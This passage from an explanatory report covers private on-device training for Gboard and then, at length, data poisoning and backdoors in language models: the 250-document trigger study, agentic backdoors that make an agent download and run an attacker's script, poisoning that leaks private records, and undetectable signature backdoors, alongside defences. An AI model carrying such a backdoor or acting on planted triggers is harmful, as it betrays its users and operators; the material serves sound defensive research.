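| Spanish, Spain | 2022 | 8.9 | 74% |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 2023 | 13.69 | 83% |
| English, US | 2023 | 4.49 | 64% |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 2024 | 0.994 | 53% |

Privacy guarantees can be stronger when more phones are available, because each phone takes part in training less often. Xu and colleagues estimated that Portugal had about 830,000 suitable phones, so each could be needed up to eight times. For Brazil, *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that more than 12,000 phones joined each round and none took part more than twice in 2,000 rounds. By then more than 30 Gboard models had formal privacy guarantees, and Google required one for every new model trained on users' text.

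Privacy reduced the keyboard models' quality far less than it reduced VaultGemma's. In live tests, the private US English model did about as well as its non-private predecessor. In five European countries, people picked 3% to 8% more of the suggestions than with the older models, which relied on counts of word sequences. The models are small, millions of phones contribute, and Google first trains them on public web text, which the privacy guarantee doesn't cover.

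The guarantee assumes that Google adds the noise. Only two of the models in 2023 also used secure aggregation, which was notably slower. If each phone added the full noise itself, nobody would have to trust the server, but the sum of 6,500 updates would contain about 81 times as much noise. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes the same choice between trusting the server and adding excessive noise, and proposes attested hardware to avoid it.

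### What Google changed in 2025 and 2026

Google first used attested servers with Gboard to find words missing from its dictionaries. InfoQ (2025) reported that this covered more than 900 languages. The servers can run only analyses that Google has published in advance, and Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* says that outsiders could discover any subversion, provided the hardware works correctly. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (December 2025) still described training models on such servers as a promising next step.

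By September 2026, Google had developed a system in which phones no longer compute model updates. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes it.

1. The phone checks that a public log lists both the software that manages the keys and the exact programs allowed to process its data.
2. It encrypts its training text, ties it to that list of programs, and uploads it once.
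3. The key manager, which also runs on attested servers, releases the decryption key only to servers running a listed program.
4. The program trains the model with differential privacy and releases only noisy results.

If a server crashes, it can't repeat rounds whose results have already been released, because a second release with fresh noise would let Google average away some of the noise.

Having all the uploads at the start lets the system schedule them so that each is reused less often. With 11.8 million uploads and 6,500 per round, it can run about 1,800 rounds before reusing one. Over 5,000 rounds, it therefore used each phone's text at most three times, compared with eight under the old system, and needed little more than half as much noise for the same privacy. The new system also reaches more people. A Japanese model trained on text from 17.8 million phones after six days of collection,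 while the old system had used 8.5 million in 38 days.

Google reports the privacy loss as ρ, which means that the Rényi divergence (see the section on noisy voting) is at most ρ × α for every α. In a live test on US English, ρ fell from 0.641 to 0.215 with no significant change in typing speed or corrections. Daly and colleagues call this a threefold reduction, but the drop is proportionally smaller on the more familiar ε scale, from about 7.5 to 4.1 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

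The largest model trained this way has only 10 million parameters. Google can see which encrypted uploads each round uses, though not their contents, so it can't claim the extra privacy that secret random batches would give. The log shows which program ran, but someone has to read the program to confirm that it adds the noise.

A hardware failure would also expose more under the new design. The servers use AMD and Intel protections of a kind that researchers have already broken. An attacker who broke them would get the text itself, while one who broke into the old server would get updates and have to reconstruct the text. For statistics, *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) combines attested servers with a form of secure aggregation that needs only one message from each phone. No server ever decrypts one person's data, so a compromised chip exposes only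 a total. The method computes totals and doesn't yet train models.

### Whom people have to trust

In a query-only service, the people in the training data trust the operator completely, and the guarantee protects them from the operator's customers. Federated learning treats the operator as a possible attacker too.

| Design | What reaches the company | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary private training | Readable text | The company to guard the text and add the noise |
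| Federated learning alone | Each phone's update | The company not to rebuild text from updates |
| With secure aggregation | The sum of the updates | The company to use real phones and send them all the same model |
| With DP-FTRL as well | The sum of the updates | The same, and the company to add the noise |
| Attested servers | Encrypted text | The chip makers, and outsiders to inspect the published programs |

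In all the Gboard designs, people also have to trust the keyboard app, which Google writes and which handles every word before any of these protections apply.

### Copies that no method covers

Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about its training text, but it doesn't protect the other copies of that text that usually exist. A message typed on Gboard is also on the recipient's phone and perhaps in a cloud backup. If the hospital with 5,000 letters fine-tunes a model at ε = 1, an administrator can still open the letters on the hospital's file server, and a contractor who labelled them for training may still have them on a laptop. Neither risk depends on ε. The leak from Together AI also exposed stored text, in that case prompts.

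Other data can also make a leaked copy more harmful. Suliman and Leith note that most of the usage data Google collects from Android carries an identifier linked to the user's Google account, which is often linked to a phone number or bank card. If typed text reached Google by another route with that identifier attached, it would be linked to a named person.

Federated learning helps with stored copies because it doesn't need a central collection of data. The 2026 system collects data centrally again, but in encrypted form, with keys that should expire after a set time, such as 30 days. The hospital has to keep its letters for medical reasons, so it can delete only the extra copies it made for training and has to rely on access controls and logs for the originals.

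## Poisoning a language model with 250 documents

Federated learning and private training limit what people can learn from the training data, but they don't stop anyone from adding to it. Most of the text that trains a large language model comes from the public web, so an attacker can poison the training data by publishing pages that a developer later collects. The attacker often wants to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd string of characters. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

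*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute conducted the study jointly. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, often 0.1%, which would mean 260 million tokens of poisoned text for a model trained on 260 billion tokens.

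### The same number for small and large models

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which is 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

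Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would respond with gibberish to any prompt ending in the trigger. The team chose this fairly harmless behaviour because they could measure it without further training.

The researchers used perplexity, which rises as text becomes more random, to compare the models' answers to 300 prompts with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 means the text is noticeably damaged. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not reliably poison any model. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

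Using 20 times as much clean text did not weaken the poison's effect. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. The clean text also hardly ever contains the trigger, so training on it probably does little to make the model unlearn the pattern.

The same held when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse those that did not. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

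### Does a backdoor survive later training?

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is about as simple as a backdoor can be. According to Anthropic's account of the study, earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that insert flaws into code or bypass safety training, and nobody knew whether the pattern would hold for larger models. The main experiment also did not include the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

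In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested the later stages in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained each model on clean example answers, human preferences and command-line tasks, which turned it into an agent that carries out requests by running commands on the user's computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's web address, and the attacker could rewrite that script at any time.

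The most effective poison stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software update. The researchers tried two triggers. One was a row of ten rare characters, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on that company's computers. The table gives the share of triggered test prompts that led the finished agent to produce the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

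| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path containing "anthropic" | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Ten rare characters | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of answers. After the first stage of training, they scored within one point of the clean models on standard tests.

These results needed about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the text, which is far more than 250. With 2,500 documents, the largest agent still produced the command on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare characters. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 50,000 documents gave only 0.8%. The researchers did not try the file-path trigger with so few documents. A harmful backdoor that survives later training therefore seems possible with a few thousand documents, but so far it has been reliable only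 with many more.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that less of their poison's effect survived fine-tuning in larger models. Their poisoned texts favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a poison rate of 0.1%, models of every size chose the favoured company about 20 percentage points more often than clean models did. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, 7.4 points of this remained in a model with 65 million parameters and 2.6 points in one with 1.3 billion. This result may differ from Hu and colleagues' because the poison had no trigger. Clean conversations can shift a model's general opinions, but they don't contradict a rule about a trigger string that never appears in them.

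Graf and colleagues also estimated how easily an outsider could get text into a training set by posting comments on other people's websites. Of about 182,000 crawled pages, 3.4% had a comment section. When the researchers inserted comments into saved copies of such pages, 71.9% of the comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed a standard set of quality filters. The overall chance for a random page is

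0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would therefore have to try posting comments on about 190,000 random pages, or about 6,300 if they picked only pages with comment sections. Spam protection on real websites would raise these numbers. The comments were also only about 37 words long, so 250 of them might have much less effect than the 250 documents in the earlier study.

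### Poisoning that makes a model leak

Limiting queries doesn't protect against a backdoor, because one prompt containing the trigger is enough to activate it. With the file-path trigger, the victim sends that prompt unknowingly. Poisoning can also weaken the protection a query limit gives the training records, because it lets an attacker learn more from each query.

Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), in *Truth Serum*, explain the principle with a simple classifier that looks up the most similar training examples and takes a majority vote. Suppose the mole service used the three most similar photographs. An attacker has a patient's photograph, which shows a benign mole, and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The attacker contributes three records:

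- a copy of the photograph labelled "benign"
- a copy labelled "malignant"
- an almost identical photograph labelled "malignant"

If the patient's record is in the data, the three closest matches are that record and the two exact copies, and the vote is two to one for "benign". If it isn't, the three closest matches are all the attacker's records, and the majority vote is "malignant". The attacker can therefore tell from a single query whether the patient's record is in the data.

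The result is less clean for neural networks, but mislabelled copies of a record have a similar effect. They lower the model's confidence in the correct label, so including the genuine record in the training data makes a bigger difference. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, eight poisoned examples raised the share of training-set members found at a 0.1% false positive rate from 7% to 59%. In an attribute inference test on census records, 16 poisoned copies raised the share of women correctly identified at the same false positive rate from 1% to 30%. Without poisoning, the attack did worse than simple imputation.

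Tramèr and colleagues also planted six-digit secrets in the training text of small language models. When the attacker added 64 poisoned sentences and controlled the words before the secret, the median number of guesses needed to find a secret fell from 9,018 to 230. To rank the guesses, the attacker had to get the model's loss on all million possible numbers, so hiding the probabilities or limiting queries would have hampered this attack.

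Later attacks work through more limited interfaces. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026), the attacker knows the wording of a form but not the number someone entered in it. The attacker adds copies of the form to the training data with random wrong numbers, each preceded by a short string of tokens. An optimisation program chooses these strings so that ordinary training makes the model less likely to complete the form with the wrong numbers. The true number then stands out. In a test on GPT-2 Small with one person's nine-digit number, 100 such records raised the probability of the model producing it from 0.003 to 0.44. The average number of attempts needed fell from about 330 to about two, too few for any practical query limit to prevent. The test conditions favoured the attacker, because the attacker had a stand-in model of the same design as the victim's and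 training made 20 passes over the data.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied the more ordinary situation of a company fine-tuning a model on conversations that its users contribute. Their attacker doesn't know any of the other users' records and sees only the text that the model returns. Each poisoned example pairs a request for a question on some topic with a question, which teaches the model to answer such requests with questions like those in its training data. With 50 poisoned examples added to 5,040 genuine ones, the share of other users' questions that the attacker recovered almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84% for a model with 14 billion parameters. The attack used about 40,000 requests. A strict limit on requests would slow it down, but the poison made each request yield almost four times as much.

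Differential privacy protects against this extra leakage because its definition already accounts for planted records. An attacker could find 59% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, as in the CIFAR-10 test, only if ε were at least 6.4.

Al Mamun and colleagues' results don't support their claim to have got around this protection. Private training stopped the model from printing the secret. They then ranked candidate numbers by how sharply the loss rose when they changed a few digits. The true number came first only when the noise was so small that ε was infinite, which means there was no privacy guarantee. At ε = 10, a very weak guarantee, it was among the top 100 candidates but not the top 50, and that test involved a single secret.

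### Why querying cannot show that a model is clean

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that customers cannot find by testing the model, whether they buy access to it or have it trained for them. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications.

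The dishonest company uses a digital signature, a cryptographic tool with two keys. The holder of the secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge one without the secret key.

1. It trains an accurate classifier in the normal way.
2. It generates a pair of keys and builds the public key into the classifier, along with a checking step.
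3. For every application, the checking step treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise, it gives its normal answer.
4. To get a loan approved, the company signs the message part of the application and writes the signature into details that nobody will notice, such as the last digits of the amounts.

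Anyone who found an input on which the altered classifier differed from the unaltered one would have forged a signature. If a forgery takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, a tester who tried a billion inputs a second for ten billion years would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding one. The proof assumes, as does most modern cryptography, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

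With access to the parameters, the bank could see the checking step in this construction but still couldn't find an input that triggers it. Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that stays hidden from someone with the parameters and the training data. It works for certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The trainer draws those numbers from a rigged distribution, and telling it apart from the proper one would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible.

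Further training may not remove a backdoor. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a trainer can rebuild any neural network so that it gives exactly the same answers and further gradient steps don't change it. Adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers can wipe out a small signature hidden in the input. But the customer has to know roughly how large a change to the input the backdoor needs, and a trainer who knows the noise level can design around it.

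All these proofs concern a dishonest trainer, not someone who posts poisoned pages. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that data poisoning leaves statistical traces that an inspector with the training data and the parameters could find. If so, a developer, who has both, could find poison more easily than a customer who can only send queries. Poisoning can also undermine membership tests, which try to determine whether a model trained on particular data. In *What Really is a Member?* (2025), Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues poisoned training sets so that these tests did much worse than random guessing.

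### A guarantee for one record against 250

Differential privacy also limits poisoning, but the limit weakens quickly as the attacker adds records. When δ is 0, each record can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to e^ε, so k records can multiply it by up to e^(kε), a rule called group privacy. If ε is 2 and a clean model would show some bad behaviour with a probability of one in a million, seven poisoned records raise the upper bound above 1, so the guarantee no longer limits the probability of that behaviour.

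| Poisoned records | Largest possible factor | Highest probability of the bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.0007% |
| 3 | 403 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 1.2 million | No limit |
| 250 | e^500, or about 10^217 | No limit |

To keep the total ε for 250 records at 2, the developer would need ε = 0.008 per record, and the noise this requires would probably ruin the model. The tighter calculation for VaultGemma limits an attacker's advantage to 0.033 per sequence of 1,024 tokens, but this limit adds up to 1, or no protection, after about 30 sequences. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so they would take up about 500 sequences.

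Private training makes it hard for a model to learn anything from a few examples, as GPT-2's trouble with made-up facts showed. A backdoor might therefore fail in a privately trained model, though the privacy guarantee doesn't ensure that it will.

### Voting with separate training data

A developer can get a guarantee against several poisoned records by splitting the data, as in PATE but without the noise. For example, 250 models could each train on a separate part of the data and vote on every answer. If a fixed rule assigns each record to a part based only on that record's content, adding a record doesn't move any others, so one poisoned record can affect only one model.

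Suppose the vote on a question is 240 to 10. If the attacker takes over k of the 240 models, the result becomes 240 − k to 10 + k, and the original answer still wins as long as

240 − k > 10 + k, so k < 115.

Fewer than 115 poisoned records therefore cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. The guarantee applies separately to each question, and a vote of 130 to 120 would withstand only four poisoned records. It does not ensure that the original answer was right.

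Even a unanimous vote of 250 models withstands at most 124 poisoned records, so this arrangement would not guarantee safety against 250 documents. A guarantee would require more than 500 models in full agreement. This calculation assumes, very pessimistically, that a single record can take over a model. If it took 250 documents to poison each model, an attacker would need 115 × 250 = 28,750 documents to overturn the 240–10 vote.

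Voting is hard to scale to large language models because each model sees so little text. The largest model in the 250-document study has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens among 250 models would give each about 1 billion, enough for only 52 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Giving every model its own 260 billion tokens would take 65 trillion tokens, five times as many as Google used for VaultGemma. The service would also have to run all 250 models for every token, and the closest vote in a long reply would determine how many poisoned records the whole reply could withstand.

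Voting is more practical for fine-tuning, where each model can be a small set of added parameters on a shared base. But a backdoor in the shared base would affect all 250 votes. A hospital with 5,000 letters would also have only 20 to train each model.

### Filters, provenance and proofs of training

Filtering the training data gives some protection. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish of the kind used in the 250-document study, but about two-thirds of the claims favouring a company survived. Rules stated in ordinary prose are also hard to filter, as are triggers that look like normal file paths. In Furukawa and Oprea's tests, the best of several detection methods had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means finding every poisoned example with no false alarms.

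A filter has to catch almost every poisoned document, because the attacker can publish more. If it removes 75% of them, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must get 1,000 into the unfiltered data. If it removes 99%, the attacker needs 25,000, which takes much more work and is easier to notice. False alarms matter less, since a developer with billions of pages can discard some clean ones without much harm. Anthropic argues that defenders have some advantage, because the attacker must choose the poison first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. This helps only if the developer keeps the data and carries out those inspections.

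Provenance records list where each document came from, when the developer collected it and what has happened to it since. They can't show that a text is harmless, but they let a developer give less weight to pages that anyone can edit, or exclude the comments on them. If someone later discovers a backdoor, the records help trace its source and find other documents from the same place. Even trusted sources need checking, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Attackers can also buy expired web addresses that a published dataset still points to, and replace the pages. If the dataset's creators stored a fingerprint of each page when they first collected it, developers could detect the change.

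A cryptographic proof of training would let a trainer convince a customer that it ran an agreed program on an agreed dataset. This would rule out the added signature check in the loan example. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, since rigged ones are enough to plant a backdoor. The customer could supply these numbers, or several independent servers could generate them together. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself, which is a serious obstacle for large models. Attested hardware would require less computation, but the customer would have to trust the chips. Neither method detects poisoned data, so if the agreed dataset contains 250 bad documents, an honest trainer will produce a valid proof and a backdoored model.

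Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what a deployed agent can do, because nobody can guarantee clean data. The operator can run the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions and require a person to approve risky commands, such as downloading and running a script. These controls work whatever the trigger is, but they don't help when the answer itself is harmful, such as a loan approval or a biased recommendation.
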